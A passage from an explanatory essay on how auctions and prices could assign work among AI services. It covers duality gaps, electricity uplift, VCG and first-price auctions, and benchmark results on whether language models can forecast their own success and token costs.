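In 1982, Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford found that such prices exist in a labour market where firms hire whole workers, if each firm regards workers as substitutes. Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, state the condition for objects in general. If some prices rise and others stay the same, a buyer must still be willing to buy every item it had chosen whose price did not rise. This holds for a buyer who can use only one item, for one who gives each item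 a fixed value regardless of the others, and for one who buys several units of the same thing and gets less from each extra unit. The columns of the payroll table are of this last kind.

A code change and its tests do not meet the condition. Suppose a company's only secure build machine has one free slot in the morning and one in the afternoon. A release service needs the morning slot to change the code and the afternoon slot to test the change. The two slots together are worth 10 to it, but either alone is worth nothing, because the company won't ship untested code and repeating the old tests is pointless. At 4 per slot, the service buys both. If the price of the afternoon slot rises to 8, the pair costs 12 and the service buys neither, even though the morning slot's price did not change.

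A reporting service would get a value of 7 from either slot but can use only one. The best plan gives both slots to the release service, for a total value of 10. To keep the reporting service out, each slot has to cost at least 7, so the pair costs at least 14. The release service will pay at most 10, so no pair of prices produces the best plan.

Gul and Stacchetti prove that for any buyer who violates the substitutes condition, there is some group of rivals, each wanting only one item, with whom no prices clear the market. With other rivals, the market may still clear. For example, if the reporting service got only 4 from a slot, a price of 5 per slot would keep it out and still be low enough for the release service.

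According to Gul and Stacchetti, Sushil Bikhchandani and John Mamer proved that clearing prices exist exactly when making the items divisible would not raise the best total. In the build-machine example, dividing the slots would raise it. The release service could have half of each slot, worth 5 to it, and the reporting service could have the other halves, which add up to one full slot, worth 7 to it. The total would be 12, while the best real schedule reaches only 10. This difference of 2 is the duality gap, and because it is not zero, no clearing prices exist.

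When items differ, diminishing returns do not guarantee that clearing prices exist. Consider a job worth 2 that a service can do on one large machine or split equally between two small ones. Returns diminish because an extra machine never adds more value than it would have added to a smaller set. If the large machine is priced at 1 and the small ones at 0.40 each, the service rents both small machines. If the price of one small machine rises to 0.90, the service switches to the large machine and also drops the other small one, whose price has not changed.

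The company can also sell the two slots as a pair. At a price of 8, the release service buys the pair and the reporting service does not. But someone must know in advance that the change and its tests belong together, unless the auction lets bidders name the bundles they want.

### How electricity markets pay for the gap

Electricity grid operators deal with indivisible work every day. A power plant is either on or off, and turning it on costs money before it sells anything. Choosing which plants to turn on is called unit commitment. Operators solve this large all-or-nothing problem and derive a price for each hour from the solution.

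When plants have start-up costs, the price can fall as demand rises. For example, in a given hour, plant 1 can produce up to 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) at $20 each. Plant 2 can produce up to 100 at $30 each, but costs $1,000 to start. Plant 3 costs $50 per MWh and nothing to start. If customers need 140 MWh, the cheapest schedule runs plants 1 and 3. One more MWh would cost $50, so that is the price. If customers need 160, the cheapest schedule runs plants 1 and 2, and the price falls to $30. *Novel Quality Measure and Efficient Resolution of Convex Hull Pricing* (2023) identifies this kind of reversal as a weakness of prices based on unit commitment, because it makes the market harder to understand.

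At $30, plant 2 earns $1,800 and spends $2,800, so its owner would do better to leave it off. American operators keep such a plant in the schedule by making a separate payment to its owner, called uplift. *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing* (2016) points out that uplift, unlike the energy price, differs from plant to plant.

The operator therefore computes the schedule directly instead of finding it by announcing prices. According to *ADMM*, Dvorkin's lecture slides from the University of Michigan, the operator first solves the all-or-nothing problem and then takes the prices from a relaxed version of it. Plants submit their costs and limits for this calculation, so the operator is a central integrator that uses prices to settle accounts.

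Operators can choose the price so that less uplift is needed. In the example, plant 2 loses $400 instead of $1,000 if the price is $40, which is its $30 plus its start-up cost spread over 100 MWh. This is called convex hull pricing, and it uses the multiplier that gives the best dual bound. *Convex Hull, IP and European Electricity Pricing* (2018) proves that the uplifts at these prices add up to exactly the duality gap, if uplift covers everything a participant loses by following the schedule instead of its own best choice. In the example, the best bound on the cost of serving 160 MWh is $4,400 and the real schedule costs $4,800, so the gap is the $400 that plant 2 loses.

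The same rule applies to the three jobs. At a price of 1.33, a company that wants A and C to run has to pay C's service 0.33, because C would be charged 5.33 for a job worth 5. A gains from running, and B loses nothing by staying out. The total uplift is therefore 0.33, the same as the duality gap. At a price of 1.25, C would break even, but B's service would miss out on a profit of 0.50, so the uplift would be larger.

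PJM runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Its official market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, publishes the cost of uplift. The *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts it at $268 million in 2024 and $764 million in 2025, or 0.6 and 1.1 percent of the total wholesale cost of power. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts it at $1,133 million for the first half of 2026, or 2.4 percent of the total, up from $568 million and 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025.

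Most of the 2026 figure comes from one month. PJM's *Market Operations Report* (2026) reports nearly $850 million in uplift for January, or almost $10.50 for each MWh customers used. Power cost about $191 per MWh in total that month, compared with $92 in December. From February to June, uplift stayed between $0.54 and $1.28 per MWh. Uplift also includes payments to plants that operators keep running for reliability, so it doesn't measure the duality gap alone. But the figures do suggest that one price per place and hour covers most of what plants need in ordinary months, and much less in a strained one.

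Since September 2021, PJM has used a price closer to the $40 in the example. It calculates the schedule, then repeats the calculation with looser minimum and maximum output limits for plants that can start quickly, and settles accounts at the prices from the second calculation. From January to July 2025, this raised average real-time prices by between 5 and 13 percent a month and hardly changed day-ahead prices. Monitoring Analytics objects that the new price no longer equals the cost of producing one more unit, which weakens plants' incentive to follow instructions. At $40, for example, Plant 2's owner gains $10 for every MWh it produces beyond the 60 in the schedule. A higher price reduces the side payments but gives plants a reason to depart from the schedule, and no single price removes both problems.

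### Tokens, machine time and design decisions

Tokens, the chunks of text by which companies meter language models, are close to the easy case. A company may run thousands of jobs against one token budget, each using a tiny share of it, and a service can often use a few more or fewer. Machine time is similar. Some AI work has start-up costs like plant 2's, such as when a coding service has to read a large program before making its first edit. With many such jobs and few shared limits, the loss from using prices stays near the value of one or two jobs. Three big jobs on a small cluster are like services A, B and C, and a company running them would do better to compare the jobs directly.

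Design decisions depend on each other, and adding more jobs doesn't remove that dependence. Suppose a company must place three parts of a program, for logins, payments and records, on two servers. Three services each protect against one kind of failure. The first gets a value of 1 if logins and payments are on different servers, the second if payments and records are, and the third if records and logins are. At least two parts must share a server, so the best possible total is 2.

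A price-setter could put a price on each shared choice, as in the circuit example, with one service paying what the other receives. Each service can separate its pair in two ways, and its average payoff over the two is its full value of 1 minus its average payment. These average payments cancel when added across the services, so the dual bound is at least 3 at any prices. No prices can lead the three services to matching choices, because the bound at those prices would then equal the value of the resulting plan, which is at most 2.

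Repeating this pattern in a larger program doesn't close the gap, because each new group of three decisions has its own shared choices and adds its own gap of 1. A program with 100 such groups would have a best total of 200 and a bound of 300. Someone has to decide which pair in each group will share a server. A side payment can compensate the service that loses, but it doesn't determine which service that is.

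## How do auctions assign work when each bidder knows only its own costs?

A price-setter acts on what the services report, and a service can sometimes gain from a false report. Suppose a company needs a set of tests written, and three services could do the job at costs of 5, 7 and 9. The company raises its offer until a service accepts. The cheapest service could accept at 5, but if it guesses that the next cheapest needs 7, it waits until the offer is just under 7. If a rival can actually do the job for 6, the rival takes it, and the work is done at a cost of 6 instead of 5. An auction can remove the reason to wait by making the winner's pay depend on the other bids.

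### Paying the winner the next-best bid

In a second-price auction, each service submits a sealed bid, the lowest bidder gets the job, and the company pays it the second-lowest bid. If three services bid their true costs of 5, 7 and 9, the first wins, receives 7 and makes a profit of 2.

The first service's bid affects whether it wins, but not how much it receives. If it bid 3 or 6, it would still win and receive 7. If it bid 8, it would lose the job and its profit of 2. The second service could win only by bidding below 5, and it would then receive 5 for work that costs it 7.

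Let c be a service's cost and m the lowest bid among its rivals. The service earns m − c if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it gains from winning only when m is above c. A bid of exactly c wins in just those cases, whatever the rivals bid, so a service doesn't need to guess their costs or assume that they are sensible. Economists call such an auction rule truthful, or incentive compatible, because no bidder can gain by misreporting its cost.

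The economist William Vickrey was the first to analyse second-price auctions, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), though stamp collectors had used them since 1893. He started from Abba Lerner's suggestion that a state agency could restore efficient allocation in markets with too little competition, and complained that nobody had worked out how the agency would do it.

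The company pays 7 for work that costs the service 5, and the extra 2 is what it pays to get honest bids. It can reduce that extra by announcing the most it will pay, which works like one more bid. With a limit of 6, the first service still wins and receives 6. But if the job is worth 10 to the company, a limit of 6 in effect misreports that value. If the cheapest service's cost had been 6.50, the company would have lost a job worth doing.

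### Several jobs at once

Suppose the company also needs a manual, and each service has time for only one of the two jobs. These are their costs:

| Service | Tests | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 11 |
| C | 9 | 12 |

A is the cheapest at both jobs. The best plan gives A the manual and B the tests, at a total cost of 13. If the company instead ran two second-price auctions, starting with the tests, honest bids would give A the tests and B the manual, at a total cost of 16. Honest bidding would also earn A only 2, from the tests. By losing the first auction, A could win the second, receive C's bid of 12 for the manual and earn 6.

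The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule assigns all the jobs together. The company collects every bid and chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. It then pays each winner the lowest total cost possible without that winner, minus the other winners' costs in the chosen plan.

Without A, the best plan would give B the tests and C the manual, at a cost of 19. B, the only other winner in the chosen plan, costs 7, so A receives 19 − 7 = 12. Without B, the best plan would give A the manual and C the tests, at a cost of 15. A costs 6 in the chosen plan, so B receives 15 − 6 = 9. The company pays 21 in total. With only one job, there are no other winners' costs to subtract, so the winner receives the second-lowest bid.

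A's profit is 19 − 7 − 6, which is the cost of the best plan without A minus the total cost of the chosen plan. A's bids can't change the 19, so A earns most when the company picks the plan with the lowest true total cost. Honest bids lead the company to that plan. The same argument applies to B and C.

The two payments would also have worked as posted prices. If the company had offered 9 for the tests and 12 for the manual, A would have chosen the manual, for a profit of 6 rather than 4 on the tests. B would have chosen the tests, for a profit of 2 rather than 1 on the manual, and C would have broken even on either. Such prices exist here because each service can do only one job, which makes the jobs substitutes.

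### Bids and dual prices

Dimitri Bertsekas used this link between bids and prices to compute the best plan. His auction algorithm, first proposed in 1979, solves the assignment problem, which is to give each person one object so that the total benefit is as high as possible. In *Auction Algorithms for Network Flow Problems*, Bertsekas (1992) observes that the algorithm's prices "can be viewed as dual variables", like the price of compute in dual decomposition.

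Suppose each job is worth 15 to the company, and a service that does a job receives the 15 but pays a charge for the right to do it. Before any charge, A gains 10 from the tests and 9 from the manual, B gains 8 and 4, and C gains 6 and 3. A service can also sit out and gain nothing. Both charges start at zero. A service without a job picks the one that gives it the most after the charge, then raises that job's charge by the gap between its best and second-best options, plus a small fixed amount ε (epsilon), here 0.25. If another service held the job, that service loses it and may bid again.

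| Bid | Service | Gain from tests | Gain from manual | New charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 9 | Tests, 1.25 |
| 2 | B | 6.75 | 4 | Tests, 4.25 |
| 3 | A | 5.75 | 9 | Manual, 3.50 |
| 4 | C | 1.75 | −0.50 | Tests, 6.25 |
| 5 | B | 1.75 | 0.50 | Tests, 7.75 |

C would now lose money on either job, so it stops bidding. A has the manual and B has the tests, which is the best plan, worth 30 − 13 = 17. Each service used only its own gains and the two current charges, and no component compared the columns of the cost table.

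Bertsekas shows in *Auction Algorithms* that when the bidding stops, every service is within ε of its best option at the final charges, so the total is within nε of the best possible, where n is the number of bidders. With three services, the plan here can be at most 0.75 short of the best. All the gains before charges are whole numbers, so any worse plan would be at least 1 short, and the auction's plan must be the best. The charges also give an upper bound on the total, as the dual function does for a price-setter. Adding the two charges to the most that each service could gain at those charges gives 7.75 + 3.50 + 5.50 + 0.50 + 0 = 17.25, slightly above the best total of 17.

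The small amount ε keeps the bidding from going on forever. Suppose three services want two equally good machines, each worth 10 to any of them, and a third machine is worth nothing. Without ε, a service's best and second-best options are equally good, so it can take a machine from another service without raising the charge, and the other service can then do the same. With ε at 0.25, the charges rise until neither good machine is worth its charge, and one service takes the third. This takes a little over 40 bids, and the number grows with the value at stake divided by ε. Bertsekas therefore recommends starting with a large ε and rerunning the auction with smaller ones, each time starting from the last charges. The method also tolerates delays, since services can bid at any time and on outdated charges.

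The final charges are 7.75 and 3.50, while the charges that match the VCG payments are 15 − 9 = 6 and 15 − 12 = 3. Both pairs support the best plan, but B keeps 0.25 under the first and 2 under the second. The difference does not matter if the bidders are only parts of a program. An independently owned B would do better to raise its bids in small steps, and if all three services did so, the charges would stop near 6 and 3.

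### Bids that describe a bidder

The Contract Net brought bidding into distributed AI, where several programs on different machines solve a problem together. The computer scientist Reid Smith outlined it in *The Contract Net* (1977) and gave the full set of messages in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). A machine with a task to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include, and a deadline. Idle machines rank the announcements and bid on one. The manager awards the contract, and the winner can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

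Smith tested the protocol in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles over a wide area. Machines with computing power but no sensors acted as managers and announced that they needed signal data. Each sensor machine waited until just before a deadline, then bid to the nearest manager it had heard from, because short distances make communication easier. The managers chose bidders that together covered their area with a suitable mix of sensors. Neither side had to know the other's criteria.

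These bids contain no prices. A sensor machine's bid gives its position and lists its sensors. Smith considered representing a task's priority with a number but rejected the idea as generally insufficient, because it assumes that all machines agree on what is important and that importance can be measured on one scale. In an earlier system, each machine bid a single number, the amount of memory it had free, and Smith wanted bids to allow a wider range of descriptions. More detailed bids leave more work to the manager, which needs a way to compare a nearby sensor of one type with a distant sensor of another.

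The protocol also does not protect against false bids, because Smith assumed that the machines cooperate. It has no payments, so a machine that exaggerates its abilities faces no penalty. Each manager compares only the bids for its own task, so the network may not reach the best overall assignment. A machine can win several contracts at once and queue them while other machines are idle. Smith accepted this to avoid extra messages, and considered the protocol best suited to jobs that divide into fairly independent parts.

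### Bundles and budgets

In the example with tests and a manual, the company could find the best plan by checking six combinations. Auctions become much harder to run when jobs are worth more or cost less together and services bid on bundles. With 20 jobs there are more than a million possible bundles. Choosing the cheapest set of bids that covers every job exactly once is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Software solves many practical cases, but with no guarantee of how long it will take.

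A shortcut for choosing the plan can also remove the incentive to bid honestly. Suppose the company accepts the cheapest bid, then the cheapest remaining bid for the other job, and applies the VCG formula to the plans this shortcut finds. With honest bids, A gets the tests and B the manual. The shortcut's plan without A would cost 19, and B's job costs 11, so A receives 19 − 11 = 8 and earns 3 after its own costs. If A instead claims that the tests would cost it 8, the company first accepts A's bid of 6 for the manual and then B's bid of 7 for the tests. A now receives 19 − 7 = 12 and earns 6. The lie also improves the plan here, but a service must know the other bids to choose a useful lie, and a truthful auction is supposed to make that unnecessary.

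A second limit is that VCG can require outside money. Suppose a client has a request worth 10 to it, one service could handle the request at a cost of 6, and each side knows only its own figure. Under VCG, the client pays the cost its request causes, which is 6, and the service receives the value it makes possible, which is 10. Someone else has to supply the missing 4, which is the whole gain from the trade. In the earlier example the company paid the 21, but a marketplace between independent clients and services may have nobody to cover the difference.

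No cleverer rule can avoid this. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one buyer and one seller of a single object, each knowing only its own figure. They proved that no trading scheme can have all of the following properties:

- Each trader does best by reporting honestly if the other does.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
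- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem assumes that the two figures are independent, that each can fall anywhere within its own range, and that the ranges overlap.

Suppose both figures are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average to secure the other three properties. The average gain from making every worthwhile trade is also 1/6, so the subsidy would be at least as large as the gain. Without a subsidy, the best possible scheme makes the trade only when the buyer's figure exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

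A simple game reaches this limit. Buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. Only 56 percent of worthwhile trades happen, but the missed ones tend to be small, so the game still achieves 84 percent of the possible gain.

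Even a fixed price does fairly well. If a third party sets the price at 0.5 and the two trade only when both are willing, neither gains by lying, and they achieve 75 percent of the possible gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that some fixed price always achieves at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where a fixed price loses nothing. The seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

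Later work has found conditions under which the theorem does not apply. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an object is worth the same amount of money to a trader however rich the trader is, and find cases in which fully efficient trade is possible. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites research going back to 1985 that established that the loss disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The problem is therefore worst for specialised services with few alternatives, and milder for routine work that many services can do.

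### A double auction for routing requests

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a double auction to assign requests to language models run by different owners. A model that has just processed the earlier part of a conversation can keep its intermediate results in a cache, so it needs less computation than another model would to answer the next question. *IEMAS* accounts for this saving when it assigns requests.

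A program called a proxy hub collects a small batch of requests and predicts the cost, delay and quality of each possible pairing of request and model. It scores each pairing by the client's value minus the model's cost and finds the assignment with the highest total. Each request needs one slot on one model, so there are no bundles, and a standard network-flow method finds the exact optimum quickly. VCG payments make truthful bidding the best strategy only if the hub finds this exact optimum.

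Suppose a model has one free slot. The first request is worth 10 and would cost 3, because the model still has the conversation in its cache. The second is worth 9 and would cost 5, because the model would have to start from scratch. The net values are 7 and 4, so the first request gets the slot. Its client pays 7, which is the cost of 3 plus the 4 that the second request would have added. The model's owner receives 3 and the hub keeps 4.

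The payments can always cover the costs here without contradicting Myerson and Satterthwaite because IEMAS treats only one side as strategic. The hub calculates a model's cost from the tokens it uses and their prices, and Liu, Guo and colleagues assume that these costs are accurate. They prove truthfulness only for clients, so the proof would not apply if owners could inflate their prices or token counts.

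The researchers compared IEMAS in simulations with four trained routers and with random routing. On multi-turn conversations, IEMAS found 80 percent of the reusable text in a cache, against 53 percent for the best rival. They report that IEMAS cut costs by about 35 percent, but that comparison is with a router that was not the cheapest rival. Against the cheapest, the saving is 27 percent. In a second test, with long contexts, IEMAS cost about 3 percent more than the cheapest rival. In a third, on questions requiring several steps of reasoning, it cost 16 percent less.

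These results provide little evidence for auctions, since they mostly show the benefit of matching requests to caches. If the reported values and costs are truthful, the payments don't change which model gets which request, so a central scheduler with the same predictions would make the same assignments. The hub is a central integrator for its batch, because it sees every value and cost. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers divide a large market into clusters, each with its own hub. In a simulation with 100 models and 200 requests, this cut computing time sharply and lowered total welfare only slightly.

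### Letting the winner pay its own bid

VCG and second-price auctions require bidders to trust whoever runs them. In a second-price auction for work, a dishonest company could receive bids of 5, 7 and 9, claim that the second-lowest was 5.50, and pay that instead of 7. In a first-price auction, the winner receives or pays its own bid, so it can check the payment. Bidders can also collude in VCG and second-price auctions.

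The drawback is that honest bidding no longer makes sense. Suppose services bid to answer a user's request, and the highest bidder wins, pays its bid and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. A service's value for the request is its expected reward minus its cost. If it bids its full value, it expects no profit even when it wins, so it bids less, which is called bid shading. When work goes to the lowest bidder, shading means asking for more than the work costs.

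Shading does no harm if everyone shades equally, because the same service still wins, but when services shade by different amounts, one that values the request less can win. Suppose one service values a request at 10 and believes that its rival's bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 8. If it bids b, it wins with probability b/8 and then keeps 10 − b, so its expected profit is highest at a bid of 5. If its rival values the request at 7 and bids 6, the rival wins, and the total value is 7 instead of 10.

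The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio of welfare under strategic bidding to the best possible welfare. It assumes an equilibrium, in which no bidder expects to gain by changing how it bids. Theorists have shown that a first-price auction of one item achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible welfare, or about 63 percent. If bidders' values are independent of one another, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5 percent.

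Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, argue that markets for AI services will usually do better than these worst cases. The Google researchers' main reason is close competition, since companies often distil their best models into cheaper ones that perform almost as well. Suppose that at least two services always value a request at no less than a fraction α of the expected best value. Neither of them can then expect to win with a bid far below that level, so the winning bid, and therefore the welfare, is at least α of the best. Of the remaining 1 − α, the auction still achieves at least 1 − 1/e. The guarantee becomes

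(1 − 1/e) + α/e.

If a rival always values the request at half the expected best value or more, α is 0.5 and the guarantee is about 82 percent.

Real competition is less reliable than this, which can weaken the guarantee considerably. If the floor is 90 percent of the expected best value but holds only 90 percent of the time, two competitive services add nothing to the basic 63 percent guarantee. Four such services raise it to 74 percent, and 16 raise it to 84 percent. The platform can help by entering its own model, which always bids its true value. This model has to reach the floor only on average, but the other bidders must trust the platform to bid honestly in its own auction.

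The second reason is that services' values may be nearly independent once everyone has seen the request. Models tend to succeed and fail together because some requests are harder than others, and bidders can see how hard a request is. The researchers proved that the 86.5 percent guarantee weakens gradually as values depart from independence. Their data offer some support for near independence. The text of a request accounted for 67 percent of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value raised this by only 5 percentage points. But they estimated each model's value from similar requests, which may overstate how much the text explains, and this measure doesn't establish how close the values are to independent in the theorem's sense.

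The theory counts only an answer's value to the user and its cost. Trivedi and colleagues assume away externalities. The guarantees would not apply, for example, if a service could earn extra by putting an advertisement in its answer, and that service might win requests it handles badly.

They then simulated auctions with EmbedLLM, a public dataset of more than 30,000 questions on mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge, with scored answers from 112 models, of which they used 110. A model's value for a question was its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost that grew with its size. The researchers sorted the questions into 20 groups. Each bidder knew its own value and the question's group, but had only statistical information about its rivals' values. A program searched for two equilibria, a typical one and one steered towards low welfare. The table gives welfare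 as a share of the best possible, and the last column shows each method's result on its worst group.

| How questions reach models | All questions | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| Best single model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| First-price auction, typical | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, steered towards low welfare | 98.8% | 93.0% |

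The researchers' formula guaranteed 79.9 percent for this market, so the auction did much better than the guaranteed minimum. Smaller markets were riskier. In a group of four models with one strong generalist and three weak or narrow ones, the winner shaded its bid by 29 percent on average, and the market lost 5.1 percent of the possible welfare. When the researchers replaced one weak model with a second generalist, the loss fell to 0.8 percent.

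These figures describe bidders already in equilibrium. Services that are still learning how to bid, or that follow simple rules, could do worse or better. The simulation also treats each model's estimated chance of success as its true chance, so every bidder knows its own chance exactly. A central router with the same estimates would reach 100 percent by definition. The auction beats the router that picks the best model for each group because its bidders know more about each question than that router. Real services would bring the same advantage only if they could judge their own chances as accurately.

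## Can AI services state their own costs and chances of success accurately?

A truthful auction gives a service no reason to misreport its cost, but the service can only report what it expects. Suppose writing a set of tests will cost a service 7, but it expects a cost of 4. It bids 4, beats a rival that could do the job for 5, is paid 5, and loses 2. The payment rule doesn't prevent this, because it only removes the reason to lie.

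An AI service also has to estimate whether it will succeed, since a language model can use its whole budget on a task and return something that doesn't work. A service is calibrated if its stated chances match its actual success rates. For example, it should complete about 80 of every 100 tasks it gives an 80 percent chance of success.

### Turning a chance of success into a bid

Suppose a buyer pays only for successful work and charges a penalty for failure. A service with a chance p of success expects to earn p times the payment. It expects to spend the cost of its tokens plus the penalty times 1 − p. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, set the two equal to find the lowest payment at which the service breaks even:

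bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

If the tokens cost $0.10, the penalty for failure is $2 and the true chance of success is 80 percent, the break-even bid is (0.10 + 0.40) / 0.8 = $0.625. A service that wrongly puts its chance at 95 percent bids (0.10 + 0.10) / 0.95, or about $0.21. It wins more often, but it loses money on average on jobs that pay less than $0.625. On a job that pays $0.40, it earns an average of $0.32 and spends an average of $0.50 on tokens and penalties.

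Fradkin and Krishnan simulate an auction in which the buyer draws a secret price at random between $0 and $1. A service that bids below that price gets the job and is paid the price, so truthful bidding is the best strategy, as in a second-price auction. With the correct bid of $0.625, a service wins 37.5 percent of auctions and gains about 5.6 cents per auction on average. If it is overconfident and bids $0.21, it wins 79 percent and loses about 1.2 cents per auction. If it is underconfident and puts its chance of success at 60 percent, it bids $1.50, never wins, and misses the 5.6-cent average gain.

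Errors in estimating token costs matter little in this example. If the service expects to spend $0.02 on tokens instead of $0.10, its bid falls only to $0.525. Such errors matter much more on long jobs. If the tokens cost $10 and the service expects to spend $2, it bids $3 for a job on which it needs $13 to break even.

A service's average success rate isn't enough to make bidding worthwhile, because the buyer can learn that rate without an auction. Suppose a task is worth 10, a strong model costs 3 and a weak one costs 1. Half the time both could do the task, 30 percent of the time only the strong one could, and 20 percent of the time neither could. After costs, always using the strong model yields 5 on average, while always using the weak one yields 4, as does running both. If each model could tell in advance whether it would succeed, each task would go to the cheaper capable model, or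 to neither if both would fail, and the average would rise to 6.6. If each can only state its average, the bids are the same every time and the buyer can do no better than 5.

### Forecasts by six models on 93 programming tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether models can predict their own success and token use on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task has tests that determine whether a fix works. They showed each task to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked each model to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. They then compared the estimates with actual runs.

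| Model | Pass rate | Mean stated chance | Tokens used | Tokens forecast | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 55,969 | 1,801 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 35,820 | 14,774 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 53,085 | 18,333 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 3,970 | 2,647 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 25,036 | 2,909 | −0.195 |
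| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 28,276 | 2,595 | −0.305 |

The pass rates differ by at most about 5 points, while the stated chances of success differ by more than 30. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated chance and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Brier skill compares this score with that of a forecaster who always states the average pass rate. Only the two Claude models beat that forecaster, and only slightly.

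All six models underestimated their token use. GPT-5.2-pro forecast about two thirds of what it used, Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 percent, and Gemini about 3 percent. *MarketBench* gives the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens as 0.02 in one place and 0.19 in another. In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a blog post about the benchmark, Fradkin and Krishnan give 0.2 overall and 0.02 for Gemini. Part of the error may have arisen because the prompt didn't mention that models could use a command line, run tests and revise their work over many turns in the actual runs.

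The researchers used the break-even formula with a $2 penalty to turn the forecasts into bids, then ran the random-price auction with a single model in each auction. The last column gives what the model would have earned with perfect forecasts of which tasks it could solve.

| Model | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
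| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

GPT-5.2 solved as many tasks as any other model but won almost no auctions. With a $2 penalty, a model that puts its chance of success at two thirds or less bids at least $1 even if its tokens are free, so it can't win. Gemini won most often because it was the most confident, but its profit is hard to reconcile with the formula. A model with the same 80.6 percent chance on every task could earn at most about $0.11 per task in this auction. To earn $0.303, Gemini would have had to forecast quite well which tasks it could solve, and its Brier skill suggests that it did not. The forecasts are therefore better evidence than the profits.

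Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short summary of its own record on the other 92 tasks, including its pass rate, average stated chance of success and usual token error. The average stated chance across the six models rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the pass rate of 79.0 percent, and the mean Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169. But average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082. The summary corrected each model's overall confidence but didn't help it tell easy tasks from hard ones. A model that solves 80 percent of tasks and gives every task an 80 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but the buyer still can't tell from its bids which tasks to give it.

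### Fifty tasks with live bidding

In a live test, the six models bid for 50 of the same tasks. Each bid included a price and a chance of success, and a program calculated a score from these, the penalty and the expected cost. The model with the best score got one attempt at a repair, without a command line or test results. If it failed, a different model got the second and last attempt. The researchers paid for all the computing, so no bidder had its own money at stake.

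| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Six models bidding | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |
| Six models, with GPT-5.2-pro assigning the tasks | 27 |
| Six models bidding, second run | 23 |
| Six models bidding after seeing their own records | 28 |

The difference between the first two rows favours bidding but is well within chance (p = 0.3). Bidding also used more computing, at about 201,000 tokens per solved task against 182,000. In the third row, one model acted as a central router, using the task descriptions and the workers' reputations. It did better than the second bidding run and worse than the first, although both bidding runs had the same set-up. Fradkin and Krishnan warn that the six-task gap between the two bidding runs is about as large as the differences they were trying to measure. They attribute the drop in the second run mainly to Gemini, which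 bid aggressively, won many tasks and did badly on them.

The test therefore can't establish whether bidding is better than a central router, or whether showing models their records helped. The researchers think access to several different models explains most of the advantage over GPT-5.2 alone. The working environment had a larger effect than any method of assigning tasks. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks when it had a command line and test results.

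### Tests of newer models

Several teams have since asked newer models to forecast their own performance. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before they took any action. One, GLM-5.2, is a large open-weights model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in a single attempt, and how far its average stated chance exceeded its true success rate.

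| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: excess confidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

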